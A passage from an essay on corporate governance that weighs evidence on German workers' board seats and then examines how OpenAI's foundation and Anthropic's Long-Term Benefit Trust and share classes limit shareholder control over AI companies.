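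Suppose the directors later decide to sell the company. A buyer would pay $12 million for the million shares, or $11.5 million if it had to guarantee the machinists' jobs for two years. An executive with 50,000 shares would lose $25,000 by insisting on the guarantee. The machinists' loyalty and confidence were useful to her before the sale, but afterward the buyer will benefit from their loyalty and she will probably have left. The statute lets her give up the $25,000 but gives her no reason to. Permission therefore seems to help workers when their interests coincide with those of managers, and to do very little for them when managers would lose money by helping. Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument about accountability predicts much the same.

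### Workers on German boards

Workers who choose directors themselves depend less on other people's goodwill. Large German companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss it. Under a system called codetermination, workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, although shareholders keep the deciding vote in a tie.

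Larger companies have workers' directors but also differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so simply comparing companies with and without such directors would be misleading. A 1994 reform allowed a better comparison. Until then, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats even if they had fewer than 500 employees. The reform removed this requirement for smaller corporations formed after August 10, 1994, but kept it for existing ones. A company formed in July therefore had to have workers' directors permanently, while a similar company formed in September needed none unless it grew past 500 employees.

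*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses German social security records to compare stock corporations formed shortly before and after the cutoff. Companies formed in 1993 might differ from those formed in 1995 for reasons unrelated to the law, so the paper also compares older and newer limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. If older companies of both types paid wages 2 percent higher than newer ones, the gap could not be attributed to workers' directors.

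*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that workers' directors had close to zero effect on wages, and that the data rule out an increase of more than about 4 percent. By comparison, American union members typically earn 10 to 20 percent more than similar non-union workers. Workers' directors also made no difference to the gap between high and low earners in a company, or to labor's share of its revenue.

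Jensen and Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with a say would use up a company's assets for their own benefit, so that investors would stop supplying capital. Jäger and colleagues found no sign of this. According to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, companies with workers' directors had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital. Jäger and Schoefer were more cautious in 2026, writing that such companies used slightly more capital relative to labor, "if anything". The safer conclusion is that workers' directors did not reduce investment. In a 2019 version of the paper, Jäger and colleagues also found no clear effect on profitability or the cost of borrowing.

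An early version also reported that companies with workers' directors outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled people. Neither finding appears in the abstract of the published version, so both deserve less confidence than the result on wages.

The study's main weakness is that the reform affected only smaller companies and a third of their board seats, so the study does not measure what happens when workers hold half the seats at a carmaker with 100,000 employees. It is even weaker evidence about the stakeholder board Evan and Freeman proposed, on which no single group would have had a majority.

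### Why a minority of seats may change little

Suppose Alder had a board of nine, with three directors elected by workers and six by shareholders. If all six shareholders' directors voted to move the factory, the move would pass. The workers' directors could block it only if at least two of the shareholders' directors joined them. Even with five of ten seats, the workers' directors would lose if the five shareholders' directors voted together and had the deciding vote. A German supervisory board does not set wages, so workers' directors have no direct way to raise them.

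Jäger and Schoefer also suggest that a seat on the board may add little because many European employers already consult their staff informally and German workers have other protection. Unions and employers' associations negotiate minimum pay for whole industries, and workers can elect a works council with a say over matters such as working hours and dismissals. American companies usually have neither, so the German results don't show whether three seats would add more there or achieve even less because the directors who held them had less support.

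Evidence from Finland and France suggests that the German results are not peculiar to one reform. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju found small increases in wages there and larger increases in productivity. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their workers, who often end up exchanging information with management but having little formal power. A 2025 study of large French companies, which had to admit workers' directors from 2015, found similar results, even though French employers and unions have considerably worse relations than those in Germany and Finland.

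Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy also examined ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or national income per person. Their estimates are imprecise because there were only ten reforms and many other things affect a country's economy at the same time.

Jäger and Schoefer report that companies do not cluster just below the size thresholds at which they must admit workers' directors. If these directors were very costly, companies would stop hiring before they reached a threshold. Workers' directors therefore seem to cost shareholders little, probably because they have little power to take anything from them.

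A few seats would still give workers information, which was Williamson's reason for sometimes wanting workers on the board. Alder's three workers' directors would hear of the plan to move the factory months before the announcement. They could check the figures and propose the shift change before the other directors had decided. That might save the factory if the board had overlooked a good alternative. If the shareholders' directors had already compared the plans and wanted the extra $500,000, the workers' directors could only object.

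### What links between fair treatment and profit can establish

Studies of the link between a company's values and its success have had mixed results. Raghunandan and Rajgopal mention a 2015 study in which Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found no connection between the values companies advertise on their websites and what investors think the companies are worth. In a 2019 study, Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim used a large employee survey and found that companies whose employees considered their work meaningful and took pride in it later earned more and had better share returns.

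Even if employees' pride rises before profits do, the company's success may have caused the pride. Employees often know that a product is selling well before the profits appear in the accounts, and people tend to be proud of working for a successful company.

Something else, such as a growing market, may cause both higher profit and more generous treatment of workers. Suppose there are 100 pump makers, half in a growing market and half in a shrinking one. Even if generosity has no effect on profit, the companies in the growing market can afford more of it.

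| | Growing market, each earning $3 million | Shrinking market, each earning $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Generous companies | 40 | 10 |
| Other companies | 10 | 40 |

The generous companies earn $2.6 million a year on average and the others $1.4 million, but the difference disappears when companies are compared within each market. A researcher who didn't know about the two markets could credit the extra $1.2 million to generosity. Researchers can correct only for causes they have thought of and can measure, and the quality of a company's managers is very hard to measure. The German reform avoids most of this difficulty, because whether a company was registered in July or September did not affect how good its managers were.

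A well-designed study can therefore show a policy's effects, but how much those effects matter depends on why someone supports the policy. The German evidence counters the objection that giving workers a third of the seats will starve a company of capital. It also weakens the case for those seats as a way to raise wages. Others think a machinist should have a say simply because he spends his working life under the company's orders, whatever happens to wages. They would care more about whether workers with directors on the board feel heard, and Jäger and Schoefer list the effect on workers' own experience among the open questions.

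## How OpenAI and Anthropic limit their shareholders' control

Shareholders in a large German company still choose at least half of its supervisory board, but shareholders in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, choose none of its directors, and public investors in Anthropic, which makes Claude, can usually expect to choose none either. Both companies develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who run them have warned that it could do enormous harm. At each company, a separate body that is supposed to protect a stated purpose chooses most or all of the directors.

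OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against other interests. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the limits on shareholders' control depend largely on who else has power over the board.

### Alphabet as the conventional case

Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives its founders unusual voting power, but only its shareholders choose its directors. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) gives each Class A share one vote, each Class B share ten and each Class C share none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the Class B shares, which has long given them more than half of the votes. A small investor in Alphabet therefore has little more influence than a small investor in Anthropic.

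Page and Brin's votes, by contrast, come with shares that are worth money. A Class B share normally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it, so a founder who sold most of his stake would lose most of his votes. The people who control Alphabet gain when its profits rise, as the economic case for shareholder control requires. Lévesque (2026) classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. She notes that Alphabet's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, nonetheless describes its mission of building AI to benefit humanity in almost the same words as OpenAI and Anthropic.

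### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had put billions of dollars into the business but had no vote on who sat on the board. On November 17 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

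An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode doesn't show what happens when directors put safety ahead of profit. It still shows that directors with undisputed legal authority may be unable to enforce a decision. OpenAI's main asset was its employees' knowledge, and if its researchers had left, the board would have kept its legal powers but controlled very little.

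Freeman's 1984 method, in which managers ask what each group can do, fits these events well. OpenAI's directors had all the votes, but the staff could leave and the investors could withhold money. A board that had listed those possibilities on November 16 might at least have prepared for them.

Many of the employees had a financial interest in OpenAI's success, so on this question they wanted much the same thing as the investors. They also succeeded because they could easily find other jobs. Alder's machinists, who live in a town with no other large employer, could not have reversed a board's decision by threatening to leave. The outcome was therefore not a victory for workers' rights, since this kind of informal power goes mainly to people who already have good alternatives.

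### OpenAI since the restructuring of 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it also keeps the power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

With its 26 percent stake, the Foundation would receive $260 million if the company paid out $1 billion to its shareholders. A stake of that size would not normally give it control, because the holders of the other 74 percent could outvote it and elect the whole board. But the Foundation has a separate right to appoint directors, so other shareholders cannot do this, however many shares they buy.

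The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to want profit. If halting the release of a model reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's shares would lose $2.6 billion, money it might otherwise have given to good causes. Directors who are supposed to protect the company's purpose may therefore favor profit because they sincerely believe that a richer foundation would do more good.

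The California agreement contains a more specific safeguard, which lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to the company's safety procedures. The committee may also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To halt a release, the committee would have to overrule that decision.

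The committee's power to stop a release is easier to judge than a general duty to balance interests, since outsiders can usually tell whether a company has released a model. But because the committee can only stop releases, it cannot make the company spend more on safety research unless it requires that spending before the next release.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A director who votes for a release on the company's board may later have to decide, on the Foundation's board, whether to remove the company's directors, including herself, after the release goes badly. OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

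Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who thinks the settlement protects the purpose better than earlier proposals. Those would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants, with little control over the business. But she worries about the shared directors because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She adds that outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI is governed because the law requires it to publish so little.

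Elon Musk, who had helped to found and fund OpenAI, sued to hold it to its original purpose. In May 2026 the court dismissed his suit because he had filed it too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had wronged people who supported it as a charity. Musk could not get an answer despite his history with the company and his place among the richest men in the world, so a ChatGPT user has no realistic chance of getting one.

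That leaves state attorneys general as the main outside enforcers of the 2025 agreement. They answer to voters, so the public has an indirect say over OpenAI that it doesn't have over Anthropic. But the attorneys general can also agree to change the agreement. A critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them for a modification if the structure stopped it from selling shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

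### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic explains that this legal form allows directors to weigh the public's interests against shareholders' returns but does not make them accountable to the public. Bebchuk and Tallarita found the same lack of accountability in stakeholder governance generally. Anthropic tried to address it by letting trustees with no financial interest in the company elect directors.

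*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the trustees would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. By October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trustees had the right to fill four.

The lawyers describe Anthropic's trust as a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. A widow who receives the income from an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustee cheats her. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and no particular person is in the widow's position. Shortly before the company published its prospectus (the document that describes a company to people who may buy its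 shares), loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Outsiders therefore could not check what the trustees had promised or who could hold them to it.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and may renew them indefinitely. Four of the five positions were filled in October 2026. Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization, chairs the trust. The others are national security specialist Richard Fontaine, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a group chosen for good governance and not specifically for AI safety.

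Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders may have picked people who care about the purpose or people unlikely to oppose the founders, and we can't tell which from the names alone.

Accounts of the trustees' power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they dislike a planned release, they can advise the company and change the directors they elected, but they cannot order anyone to cancel it. Frazier found no clear statement in the prospectus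 of who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

A vacancy also weakened the trustees' right to elect a majority of the board. According to loops, they had filled only three of their four seats in early October. Three other directors were serving, so the board was evenly split, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

### The founders' share and everyone else's

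Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Its original prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), set out five classes of shares, and the company kept them in the final version.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
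| F | A company formed by the seven founders | No | 50.1 percent of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Shareholders use general votes to fill the three board seats that the trustees don't fill and to decide most other questions put to them. The founders win any such vote with the single Class F share if most of them agree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Issuing more Class A shares would not change this, because it would divide the same 49.9 percent of the vote among more people.

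Amazon and Google supplied substantial capital to Anthropic but have no general votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company after the offering and Google held 13.4 percent, all in Class N shares. Together they are entitled to more than a quarter of whatever Anthropic pays its shareholders.

The seven founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, and together they hold roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings. If they do, they will have about 2 percent of the shares but still cast 50.1 percent of the general votes. Page and Brin would lose control of Alphabet if they gave away that much of it.

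Jensen and Meckling's reasoning about the manager who buys expensive furniture applies here. If the founders wasted $1 billion of Anthropic's money today, they would together lose about $100 million. After their gifts, they would lose about $20 million. The gifts will therefore weaken their incentive to chase profit at the public's expense, but also their incentive to be careful with other people's money. The trustees have neither incentive because they have no financial interest in Anthropic.

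Ordinary investors gain influence in two situations. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of the Class A votes favored a proposal, 60 percent of the founders' votes would too, and it would pass. The founders' Class F share of the vote also disappears once the company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Even then, investors could not quickly replace the directors they elect because, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers.

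### Who can overrule the trustees

Before the offering, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to the company's description of its "failsafe" provisions, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. A paper that Fortune reported on in June 2026 described this shareholder power as the main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. It rated Anthropic's structure as the better of the two but said neither company had resolved the tension between purpose and profit.

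Another check in the prospectus involves the employees. One of the trustees' four seats is a "designated" seat. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), when the trustees choose the director for that seat, or remove her without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval, and the decision then goes to an employee vote.

The trustees control three board seats outright and the founders control three, so whoever holds the seventh, the designated seat, can decide a divided vote. Suppose the trustees want to fill that seat with someone who would slow down new releases, and the founders object. The president, Daniela Amodei, is a founder and sits on the nominating committee. If she persuades the committee to refuse and the employees side with it, the trustees can't install their candidate. The committee and the employees can also keep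 in office a designated director who tends to vote with the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that the trust will dominate only after enough founders have left.

This gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. It has a better claim to legitimacy, since everyone knows the procedure beforehand and nobody has to threaten to resign. It also fits the argument that employees have a special claim to a say because they work under a company's orders. But it is much narrower than the German system, in which workers elect their own directors, because Anthropic's employees decide only when the committee and the trustees disagree about one seat. Technology companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so employees may not be neutral when a cautious candidate could lower the share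 price.

### What becomes of the older arguments

| Question | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors? | Shareholders, with the founders holding most votes | The Foundation | Trustees appoint four of seven; the founders' votes normally decide three |
| Who gets the profit? | Shareholders | Shareholders, including the Foundation with 26 percent | Holders of Class A and Class N shares |
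| Whose interests must directors weigh? | Shareholders', with wide discretion over how | Shareholders', affected people's and the stated benefit | Shareholders', affected people's and the stated benefit |
| Who can enforce that? | Shareholders | The Foundation, state attorneys general and holders of enough shares | Trustees, by changing their directors, and holders of enough shares |

The best case for saying that shareholders own a company was the engineer who bought every share in Alder and could then choose its board. If she bought every Class A and Class N share in Anthropic, she would be entitled to every dividend, but the founders would outvote her by 50.1 percent to 49.9, and the trustees would still choose the other four directors. She could not dismiss any executive. Someone might still call her the owner because the profits are hers, but the word would no longer imply that she controlled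 the company or that its directors owed her obedience.

Arguments based on what investors were promised also support these structures. Easterbrook and Fischel relied on what people expect when they buy shares. Anthropic told buyers on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and the public benefit. Investors who bought at $83 cannot fairly complain of a broken promise if the directors do so. Friedman himself did not object to people setting up a company for a purpose other than profit, provided they used their own money or that of investors who knew about the purpose.

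Williamson's argument seems to fare worse. He expected investors to demand control of the board, or a much higher return, when they funded assets that a company can't resell. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its offering and a simultaneous private sale, according to Zinner, without giving the buyers control. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading. Perhaps investors trusted the founders because the founders' own shares were worth about $20 billion each. Perhaps they would have paid more for shares with real votes, which would support Williamson, but there is no price for such shares to compare with.

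Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listed since 1980 with several share classes, as a group, beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Technology companies with a single class trailed comparable shares by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are best able to insist on keeping control, so the figures don't show that weak shareholders make a company prosper.

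Investors can also protect themselves by contract, as lenders do. Google, Broadcom and other suppliers hold shares in Anthropic without general votes, but their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A supplier that can withhold $10 billion of financing when a condition isn't met may have more influence on some decisions than an investor with a million votes. Zinner rightly cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

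### A purpose without voters

OpenAI and Anthropic are doubtful examples of stakeholder theory in practice. Evan and Freeman wanted every stakeholder group to have its own directors. Four of Anthropic's directors are elected by people who are supposed to protect a purpose, and users, suppliers and communities elect none. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board, and those groups have no part in appointing the Foundation's directors.

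Suppose a new model lets publishers replace 50,000 translators. The directors have to consider the translators because the company's conduct affects them. But the translators don't elect anyone, and they can't sue unless they hold enough shares. The trustees may conclude, perhaps rightly, that cheap translation benefits humanity as a whole. A translator who lost her income would still have had no part in the decision, and the trustees' purpose doesn't entitle her to notice or compensation.

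Defenders of the trust can reply that nobody knows how to give everyone affected a vote. In Freeman's wide sense, almost everyone alive, along with people not yet born, may be a stakeholder in a company that builds powerful AI. A small body with a purpose can at least consider people who could never take part in an election. It can also act quickly, and its members don't have to bargain on behalf of rival groups. These advantages over a stakeholder board may be enough to justify the trust as a check on investors.

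These arrangements don't answer Friedman's point about political legitimacy, which was that executives have no mandate from the public to decide what is good for it. His comparison with taxation was weak when customers could buy another pump. It is stronger for AI companies, because people can't opt out of the effects of a dangerous AI system by choosing a different supplier. The stronger the case that these companies' decisions affect everyone, the harder it is to accept that four or five people who choose their own successors should represent humanity. Legislators and the state officials who enforce the law have a better claim to do that, even if they work more slowly.

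The trustees can still be useful without representing anyone. A judge doesn't represent the people in her court, and we trust her partly because she gains nothing from the verdict. But for the comparison to hold, trustees would need published terms and would have to give reasons that outsiders could examine. The public could then criticize their reasoning, which would make them modestly accountable even though they are unelected.

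### Whether financial pressure prevails anyway

Lévesque doubts that any of these arrangements changes what companies do. She compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose legal forms differ greatly, and concludes that all three settle tensions between their missions and their finances "in favor of financial interest". She argues that this happens because AI needs so much capital that companies must keep investors satisfied, whoever elects their directors.

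Anthropic's accounts support part of this explanation. Zinner puts its spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The money from the offering would cover the first year but not the rest, so the company needs large and growing sales. If it stopped releasing models for a year, its revenue would suffer, but it would still have to meet these commitments. Anthropic would owe the same amount even if the trustees replaced all four of their directors.

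The pressure is less immediate than these numbers suggest. Mowshowitz calculates that before the offering Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can afford a short delay, but its directors would face a much harder choice if sales fell below what the contracts require.

Anthropic may not choose to delay even if it is able to. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

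Suppose Anthropic delayed training a new model for three months to make its systems more secure, and lost sales as a result. That would count against the strongest version of Lévesque's claim, because a company that resolved every tension in favor of money would not hold back its next product. But one company's delay might gain the public little time. If a rival built an equally dangerous model a week after Anthropic would have, the three-month delay would postpone the danger by only a week. The delay might still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own security.

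Such a delay would reveal even less about the governance structure. If the chief executive chose it himself, it wouldn't show whether the directors chosen by the trustees could impose one over his objection. Alphabet's board could lawfully make the same decision without a trust, by arguing that a more secure model would protect the business. Anthropic's structure might make the decision easier by removing the risk that shareholders would vote the directors out. A better test of the trust would be a delay that the founders resisted and that cost investors a lot of money.

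OpenAI has postponed its own share sale. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) report in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that in September 2026 Altman linked the postponement to worries about safety. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes him as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By staying private, OpenAI avoids the quarterly demands of public investors for a while, but it also avoids having to publish a prospectus. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's trustees, founders and employees' votes comes from the prospectus that Anthropic had to file. When OpenAI sells shares, buyers will learn more about how the Foundation uses its power over the board, and the attorneys general may have to decide whether to let OpenAI weaken that power.
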